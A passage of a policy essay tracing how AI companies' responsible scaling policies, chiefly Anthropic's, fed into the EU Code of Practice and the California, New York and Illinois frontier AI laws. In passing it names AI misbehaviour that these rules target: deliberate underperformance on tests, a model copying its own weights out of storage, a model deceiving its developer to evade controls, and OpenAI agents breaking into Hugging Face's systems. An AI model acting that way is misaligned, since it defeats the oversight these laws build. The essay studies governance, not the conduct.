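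Anthropic's commitment is best read as real but weak. A promise that its maker can revise still has some force if revising it is embarrassing, and the old policy did lead Anthropic to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected. The prospect of embarrassment was enough when a requirement was difficult but feasible, though not when keeping the promise might have meant falling behind competitors, which is the situation a pause commitment is meant for.

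### The new policy in use

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. After readers pointed out unclear wording, version 3.1 specified that the threshold for automated research meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. This is a small example of criticism improving a policy, as METR had hoped. Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic could still pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers.

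Version 3.4 made the policy stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic now has to disclose each redaction in the public reports, but it must show the complete reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The new version also redefined the research threshold again. If progress in a normal year would multiply effective compute by 9, doubled progress would multiply it by about 81. AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not count toward the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without them.

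The new documents are substantial. According to its contents list, the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to the danger of misaligned models, including Claude's own review of the analysis. Anthropic has also met some of the Roadmap's goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months before the target date, and tested it against the results of its public bug bounties. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself that it had met it, but it had published the criterion eight months earlier, so it could not easily have weakened it afterwards.

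The best evidence for the new approach is METR's external review of part of the August report, for which it had access to a private version and other confidential data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not declared crossed. METR used Anthropic's own data to question the company's judgement publicly, and none of the three original frameworks guaranteed that kind of outside scrutiny.

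Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's accompanying report on the speed of AI development. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but thought the details would have helped others develop AI faster.

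Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the announcement in a filing for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

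Anthropic's declaration gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. The company was willing to say that it had crossed a high threshold once doing so no longer meant an automatic halt. But METR had just raised the question in public, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things, so the new policy may not have prompted the declaration. Crossing the threshold also now requires little of Anthropic. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are all well protected, and because it tied its decision to future models, it is unclear whether external review has become compulsory.

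Anthropic has since taken on some obligations outside the RSP. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is a firm rule, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic was also considering revising the RSP again to preserve human control over AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

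Anthropic also now meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of the RSP. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the framework weaker than the RSP and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. If he is right, regulators are least able to enforce Anthropic's most detailed promises.

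### Independent grades

Lily Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in December 2025. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve. If companies had been racing to the top, at least one should have scored closer to 52%, since the better practices were public and free to copy.

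Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade companies on their conduct as a whole, including their frameworks. In December 2024 they gave Anthropic a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The grades rose modestly, but the institute changed its questions and reviewers between editions, and companies can raise their grades by disclosing more without binding themselves to anything. The institute is also hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. METR's count of what the frameworks contain does not measure progress either, because it does not assess their quality, and its latest edition came out before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

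Prediction 2 was right about disclosure but mostly wrong about how far developers would bind themselves. Anthropic publishes far more about its models than it did in 2023, and METR has been able to contradict it using inside knowledge. The RSP contributed to this disclosure, because the Risk Reports grew out of a report Anthropic wrote to show it had met its ASL-3 standard. But by 2025 all three leading developers had allowed themselves to depart from their commitments if competitors were careless, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, the best known of any company's. Criticism led Anthropic to clarify its definitions but not to restore the commitment.

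## What European law took from the policies

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, the European Union had been working on its AI Act for more than two years. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and puts extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. It is a good test of prediction 3, that governments would turn RSPs into binding law, but some of those duties are older than RSPs, so it is hard to tell how much the Act took from them.

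### The Act and the Code

The extra duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can be used for many different tasks. Systemic risk is a danger that comes specifically from capabilities at or near the frontier and could spread widely through the European market. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

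Article 55, as quoted in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), sets out four duties. A provider must evaluate its model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The article doesn't mention capability thresholds or pauses, and it leaves open how far a provider has to reduce a risk.

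The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it over nine months, with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues responsible for the safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can adequately show compliance with the Act by following the Code, which gives them more legal certainty than other methods. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

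Unlike the Act, the Code is not binding, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. A signatory that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law, but it would need another way to convince the regulator that it had met its duties under Article 55.

### From framework to release

The full text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, contains ten commitments. For a company preparing a new model, the main steps are these:

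1. Write a framework. The company describes its risk tiers, the safeguards it would need at each tier, who is responsible for managing the risks, and when it expects its models to reach the next tier. It reviews the framework at least once a year and records any departures from it. This is an RSP in all but name, except that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy.

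2. Identify systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. This list is broader than some companies had chosen for themselves. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework three months earlier.

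3. Analyse each risk. The company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using state-of-the-art tests. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. RSPs also rely on capability tests, but the Code's standards are more detailed. It suggests, for instance, that testers need at least 20 business days for most risks.

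4. Set risk tiers. For each of the four named risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. These are capability thresholds under another name.

5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company compares its findings with its own criteria and adds a safety margin, in case the tests missed something, the model improves or the safeguards fail. Anthropic had dropped its fixed margin in October 2024. The Code requires a margin but does not say how large.

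6. Proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. This is the central promise of an RSP. Unlike the leading companies' policies in 2025, the Code has no escape clause for careless competitors.

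7. Report to the AI Office. By the time the model goes on the market, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

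8. Bring in outside evaluators. Independent experts must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier one that met the Code's conditions, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them if they follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

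The Code goes furthest beyond the company policies in its requirements for reporting and outside testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still decided for themselves when outsiders should test their models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two days if a model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five if it contributes to a serious cyberattack or copies its own weights out of secure storage.

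Its security rules are also demanding. Signatories must plan for an attack by roughly ten professional hackers working for several months with up to €1 million, and for threats from insiders. Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard two months before the Code appeared. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter as a whole set a minimum standard well beyond current industry practice.

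### Who decides what is acceptable

At first, the company writes the criteria, applies them and decides whether to go ahead. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no capability level at which a company must stop, so a company that wanted to release a risky model could set its tiers high or argue that modest safeguards were enough.

But it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office. The framework must explain how the criteria keep risk acceptable, and the report for each model must give a detailed justification. The Code also requires "appropriate" measures, which it defines as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever the providers of these models accept as best, so if the leading companies weakened their safeguards together, that part of the standard would weaken too. The state of the art offers some protection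 against this, because it includes research and governance that go beyond what the companies already do.

The timing of these requirements also limits them. Signatories must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and their report is due at about the same time. During development, they have to run lighter tests. The rule on whether to proceed covers development and use as well as release, but a company could use a powerful new model internally for months before it had to report on it to the AI Office. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better on this point because they cover some internal models.

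The public also sees less than the regulator, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What changed during drafting

In their first draft, in November 2024, the experts listed six systemic risks and planned to support the rules with key performance indicators, which would have shown whether a company had met each requirement. The final text has four risks and no indicators. Large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research are no longer separate risks. Discrimination is one of many examples that companies should consider, and automated AI research is listed among the possible causes of losing control.

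The third draft, of 11 March 2025, introduced two of the most important changes, according to LexisNexis (2025). It removed the performance indicators and asked companies to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. Later that month, members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the drafts narrowed a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed. They called this undemocratic and too favourable to large technology companies, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some of the lawmakers who had shaped the Act blamed lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

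Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made a similar case in April. They found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting process (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the Code. The experts then missed their 2 May deadline, amid what *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* (Agence Europe) called an intense lobbying campaign.

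Some objections had nothing to do with protecting the largest developers. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, argued in *EU AI Act* that the choice of systemic risks would exclude smaller companies and researchers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that he thought large companies could mostly manage even the draft's most demanding requirements. If he was right, difficulty of compliance was not a strong reason to loosen them.

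The lobbying probably had some effect. When the Commission published the Code, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen recommended it to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But companies did not get everything they might have wanted, since the rules on proceeding, reporting and outside evaluation all survived. The first draft had also left the thresholds open, asking companies to sort dangers into tiers and asking readers what those tiers should be.

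### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It evidently found the chapter closest to an RSP easier to accept than the other two. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

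Of the twelve companies with published frameworks, six signed the whole Code and xAI signed part of it. The other five (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia) are not listed as signatories, and neither are DeepSeek, MiniMax or Zhipu. Mistral AI and IBM, which had promised frameworks at Seoul but not delivered them, did sign. Under the Code, each will need a framework if it offers a model with systemic risk.

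A company can't escape the Act by refusing to sign. Unlike a company that ignored the Seoul commitments, Meta has to meet the same legal duties as the signatories if it sells a sufficiently advanced model in Europe.

### Enforcement

Companies had these duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to fine them on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the EU could now inspect AI models, block their access to the market and impose fines. The Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

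Euractiv reported in the same month that the EU had asked AI developers to detail their security practices. Such a request can show whether a company has done the work it claims. It is a much smaller step than rejecting a company's view of acceptable risk, the power that would make the rule on proceeding a real constraint.

Using that power would take expertise. In July 2025, the experts who wrote the safety chapter published a statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, urging the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff, but thought they were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They also warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5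 to 15 companies. A regulator with too few staff for that workload would have to take many companies' assessments on trust.

### Where the duties came from

European proposals to regulate general-purpose AI came before Anthropic's RSP. In late 2022, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), member states proposed applying some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, but left the hardest questions to the Commission. In June 2023, the European Parliament's negotiating position included a duty for developers of general-purpose models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The final Act would therefore probably have included a general duty to assess and reduce risks even if no company had published an RSP.

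The evidence of influence is much stronger for the Code. Its final chapter cites neither a company framework nor the Seoul commitments, but the Act required the Code's drafters to take international approaches into account, and the first draft shows some of the approaches they had in mind. It suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model with capability X must have mitigations Y. Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* uses the same formula, including the letters X and Y. The draft also required at least one tier at which risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which is very close to the test that companies had accepted at Seoul six months earlier.

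The final version no longer contains either phrase. Its terms for identifying, analysing and accepting risk come from established risk management, the field whose methods simeon_c had accused RSPs of misusing in 2023. Other industries also refuse to proceed when a risk is unacceptable, so that rule alone is not evidence of borrowing from RSPs. The more distinctive borrowing is the set of tiers based on a model's capabilities, with the safeguards for each tier written down in advance.

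In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that officials cared enormously about which safety measures were feasible without slowing the industry much, and that it was far easier to require something companies already did. As an Anthropic employee, he had an interest in this account, but it fits the Code. The Code requires in detail the kind of document that leading companies had already written, and is least specific about when they must stop.

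### Does Europe already require a pause?

In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment partly because the original plan depended on governments, and no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or pauses under certain circumstances. One reader replied that Measure 4.2 of the Code required exactly that, and asked how the Code differed from the kind of regulation that would have held Anthropic to its old policy.

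Signatories to the Code promise that if they find a model's risks unacceptable, they will not continue developing, releasing or using it until the risks are acceptable. Anthropic signed the Code more than six months before it rewrote its RSP, and the rewrite did not release it from this promise. Anthropic can't set the promise aside merely because a competitor is moving faster.

Karnofsky was right that the Code doesn't require specific safeguards for the most dangerous models. Anthropic had named thresholds and could not meet the requirements attached to them. Under the Code, a company in that position can revise its criteria if it can justify the revision to the AI Office. A law that held Anthropic to its old policy would have had to set the thresholds itself or let a regulator veto changes to them.

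The Code is strong at the middle levels of the five-level scale of stringency. Signatories must follow their frameworks (level 2), and the Code prescribes much of what those frameworks contain (level 3), though mostly in the weak form that lets each company set its own thresholds. It also requires outside evaluation (level 4), with exceptions. It is surprisingly weak at level 1, because it requires publication only under certain conditions. The Act itself provides part of level 5 by letting the Commission restrict or recall a model on the European market, but this is not a general power to halt training.

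Prediction 3 largely came true in Europe, and earlier than many of its critics would have expected. The Code contains more of the 2023 proposals than Karnofsky suggested, including the commitment not to proceed. The value of that commitment depends on whether the Commission is willing to tell a company that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong.

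## What American states and the federal government adopted

The United States had nothing like the EU's AI Act when RSPs appeared, so American lawmakers who wanted to regulate frontier models had to start almost from scratch. This makes their laws a clearer test than the European ones of whether governments would turn company policies into binding rules.

### A bill that came before the policies

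In September 2023, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294, a roughly three-page outline for a state AI safety law. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that AI labs "would be required to practice responsible scaling" under the bill. Companies would have to tell the state which dangers they tested for, what extra safety measures they would take if they saw warning signs, and under what conditions they would think it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model. A reviewing body would assess these plans and carry out audits where necessary. Developers that failed to take proper precautions would be liable for the damage.

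Wiener's proposal is very close to METR's list of what a good RSP contains because he had consulted METR's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center. His press release quotes the center's founder, Paul Christiano, as saying that California could hold labs accountable by requiring such policies "without meaningfully slowing down innovation". METR cited the press release among existing discussions of responsible scaling when it published its explanation of RSPs about two weeks later.

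A Californian legislator therefore got the idea directly from the researchers who had developed it, shortly before Anthropic published the first company policy that anyone could copy. The proposal was also fairly strong. With a reviewing body that had the power to audit, SB 294 would have been at level 4 on the stringency scale.

But SB 294 was an intent bill, which lawmakers use to invite comments before they write the full text. It did not move forward, according to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's full-length successor bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their report to rework a narrower bill, SB 53.

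### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that trained a very powerful model before it had much revenue would be exempt from most of these duties.

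The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a hacker closely directed the model would fall outside this definition.

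The core section of the statute, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces, and the provisions around it impose these main duties on large developers:

- Publish a framework. It must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year.
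- Follow the framework. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, so breaking its own policy breaks the law.
- Report before release. By the time a new model comes out, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. It can do this in the system card, the technical report that companies usually publish with a model anyway.
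- Report on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The public does not see these.
- Report incidents. The developer has 15 days to tell the same office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
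- Be truthful. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas a signatory to the EU Code has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt. The main exception to SB 53's harm requirement is deception. If a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it when the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

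SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Newsom's experts had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might not break any existing law, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. SB 53 largely solves that problem by making the policy binding. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide that METR published for AI company staff, explain that any employee based in California can now report a violation of the company's published policy to the government without facing retaliation. Contractors were removed from the specific whistleblower provisions shortly before the bill passed, so those provisions leave out many of the outside experts who test models.

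The penalties are small. The state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

### What SB 53 leaves to the company

The law requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds, but it does not specify where they should be or set a maximum level of risk. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the law does not specify what should follow from that review. A developer could comply by writing that its executives will read the risk assessment before making a decision, and then having them read it.

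According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Companies only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework with no conditions for halting development, like Amazon's and xAI's in December 2025, can meet this requirement. Under the EU Code, by contrast, signatories must not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable.

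SB 53's list of required subjects does have some effect. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, which covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Two months later, as Williams and Freund noted, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations from its RSP. The company's legal document therefore covers dangers that its voluntary policy no longer does, as one would expect from a law that specifies which subjects a company must address but lets the company decide what to promise.

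### What happens when a company deletes a promise

Suppose a large developer says in its framework that it will pause training if a model crosses its bioweapons threshold before certain safeguards are ready. This then happens, but the company wants to continue training.

If a company continues, it has violated its own framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also tells the public it is following the framework, it has probably broken the rule on false statements.

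A developer that deletes a promise to pause before acting against it has probably not broken the law. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define the term, but a company would struggle to argue that removing a promise to pause was immaterial. The law requires nothing more. The developer needs no approval and does not have to wait, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors are not pausing" would be enough.

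The statute also doesn't say whether a company can act on a revised framework before publishing it, which the company has 30 days to do. If it can, a developer could drop the promise, resume training the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A court might instead decide that the published version remains binding until the company replaces it, which would at least force the company to announce the change before acting on it.

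Anthropic's conduct suggests that a company could also keep its promise out of the legal document altogether. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the accompanying post, Anthropic said that its Frontier Compliance Framework would cover SB 53 and other regulations, while the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy". It also praised the new law for preventing companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition increased.

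Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nine weeks later. It did so publicly and with a long explanation, so its claim about the law was literally correct. But the law had little to do with it, because the commitment was in the RSP, which is not the document Anthropic has named as its framework under SB 53. The RSP would also fit the law's definition of a framework (documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks), and an attorney general could try to argue that both documents are binding. That would be difficult, since the law requires one framework from each developer and Anthropic has named the other document. The rule against misleading statements applies to the RSP and to Anthropic's Risk Reports, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

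Moving the pause commitment into the legal framework would not have saved it, since Anthropic could have deleted it there with the same explanation. Whether a promise is in the legal framework or a voluntary policy matters more for ordinary promises that are easy to check. For instance, Anthropic finished a round of safety tests three days late, which was only an embarrassment under a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a company that missed a testing schedule in its framework by three days might have to explain itself to the attorney general, but not if it had only promised to test "regularly".

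SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. The law firm Davis Polk told developers that the duty to carry out whatever practices they describe creates "an additional source of compliance risk". Developers can reduce that risk by describing fewer practices or describing them less precisely. The incentive is probably weak because the penalties are so low, and Anthropic may also have wanted a single document that would satisfy several governments. But the incentive works against the 2023 plan, in which companies would test demanding commitments so that governments could adopt the best of them.

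### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, before SB 53 became law. Its first version had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones, and it protected whistleblowers, including contractors. The final law is much closer to California's. The main differences, according to Kodama and Chen, are that New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and write more detailed frameworks. The final law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

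Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, and much of the same wording. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out how this works:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
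- The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

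The Illinois law is the first in America to require outside checks of this kind. An earlier version of California's SB 53, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves, would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them to meet opponents' objections. Illinois revived the idea with a start date two years earlier.

The audits have a serious limitation, however. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, they confirm only whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can find that a company broke its promise to test for bioweapons risk before release, but has no authority to object that the company set its threshold far too high. The audits also give companies slightly more reason to make modest promises, because a company that promises more gives its auditor more to find. But they will make it much harder for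 a company to break a promise unnoticed. In California, outsiders still have to rely mainly on the company and its employees to learn of broken promises.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is too small to matter to a frontier developer.

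| Level of stringency | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a policy | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 |
| 2. Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Meet minimum content | Subjects only | Subjects only, in more detail | Subjects only |
| 4. Submit to outside checks | No; companies only describe how they use outsiders | No | Yearly audit from 2028, against the company's own framework |
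| 5. Be stoppable by an authority | No | No | No; companies must register, but not show that a model is safe |

California returned to outside checks on AI developers in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Both proposals aimed to build a trustworthy auditing profession, which Illinois will need by 2028. In that form, neither would have required developers to be audited or let the state stop a model.

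The three state laws give no power to slow AI development, and the legislators who wrote them seem to agree. On 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI had released its first model with "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the legislators wrote to the leading AI companies. They did not propose using their laws to slow development. Instead, they asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and have third parties verify it, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Senator Scott Wiener's office. They stressed that this would not replace government action. Still, three years after SB 294, the legislators who had done most to turn responsible scaling into law were asking companies for another voluntary commitment.

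### Washington

The federal government has not passed a comparable law, and has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states had created "essentially a national framework" without federal action.

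The effect of replacing state laws with a federal one would depend largely on what the federal law required. Anthropic wants a national transparency standard much like SB 53, with published frameworks, system cards, whistleblower protections and flexible requirements that don't prescribe technical methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" at the national level. It points out that several companies had reported in 2025 alone that their models posed a greater risk of enabling biological threats, and that several had found people using their models for cyberattacks.

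The objection has become stronger since Illinois acted. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode the states, it would extend California's rules to the whole country but cancel Illinois's audits, the only compulsory ones. Illinois's law lets developers follow federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules are at least equivalent and include independent audits. That clause would not protect the audits if Congress expressly overrode the whole law.

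Some federal lawmakers want more than transparency. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress from Representative Trahan's office, provides for "independent verification organizations" that would need a licence. Licensing them would address a weakness of the Illinois approach, in which each developer hires its own auditor, subject to state rules on competence and conflicts of interest.

The federal government has so far produced another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he chose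 Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

The accord is more ambitious than the promises companies made to the White House in July 2023 because it provides for an external auditor, which California's law does not require. But companies can legally ignore the accord, so it does not reach even level 1 of the scale. Voluntary commitments at the federal level have so far led only to more voluntary commitments.

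### Whether RSPs caused these laws

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own RSP, had "helped to inform" early AI policy. It gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as examples, and said that encouraging such transparency rules was exactly what it had intended the RSP to do. Williams and Freund go further, calling company frameworks a foundation for all three. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but the evidence for it in California is unusually good.

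The best evidence is in the findings that open SB 53. One of them, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. It adds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, so the state needed to make this compulsory.

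Senator Scott Wiener made the same argument to the public. While SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's signature, Wiener's office announced in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. He had argued similarly for SB 1047 the year before, telling NPR (2024) that the state was only asking the large labs to do the testing they had already agreed to.

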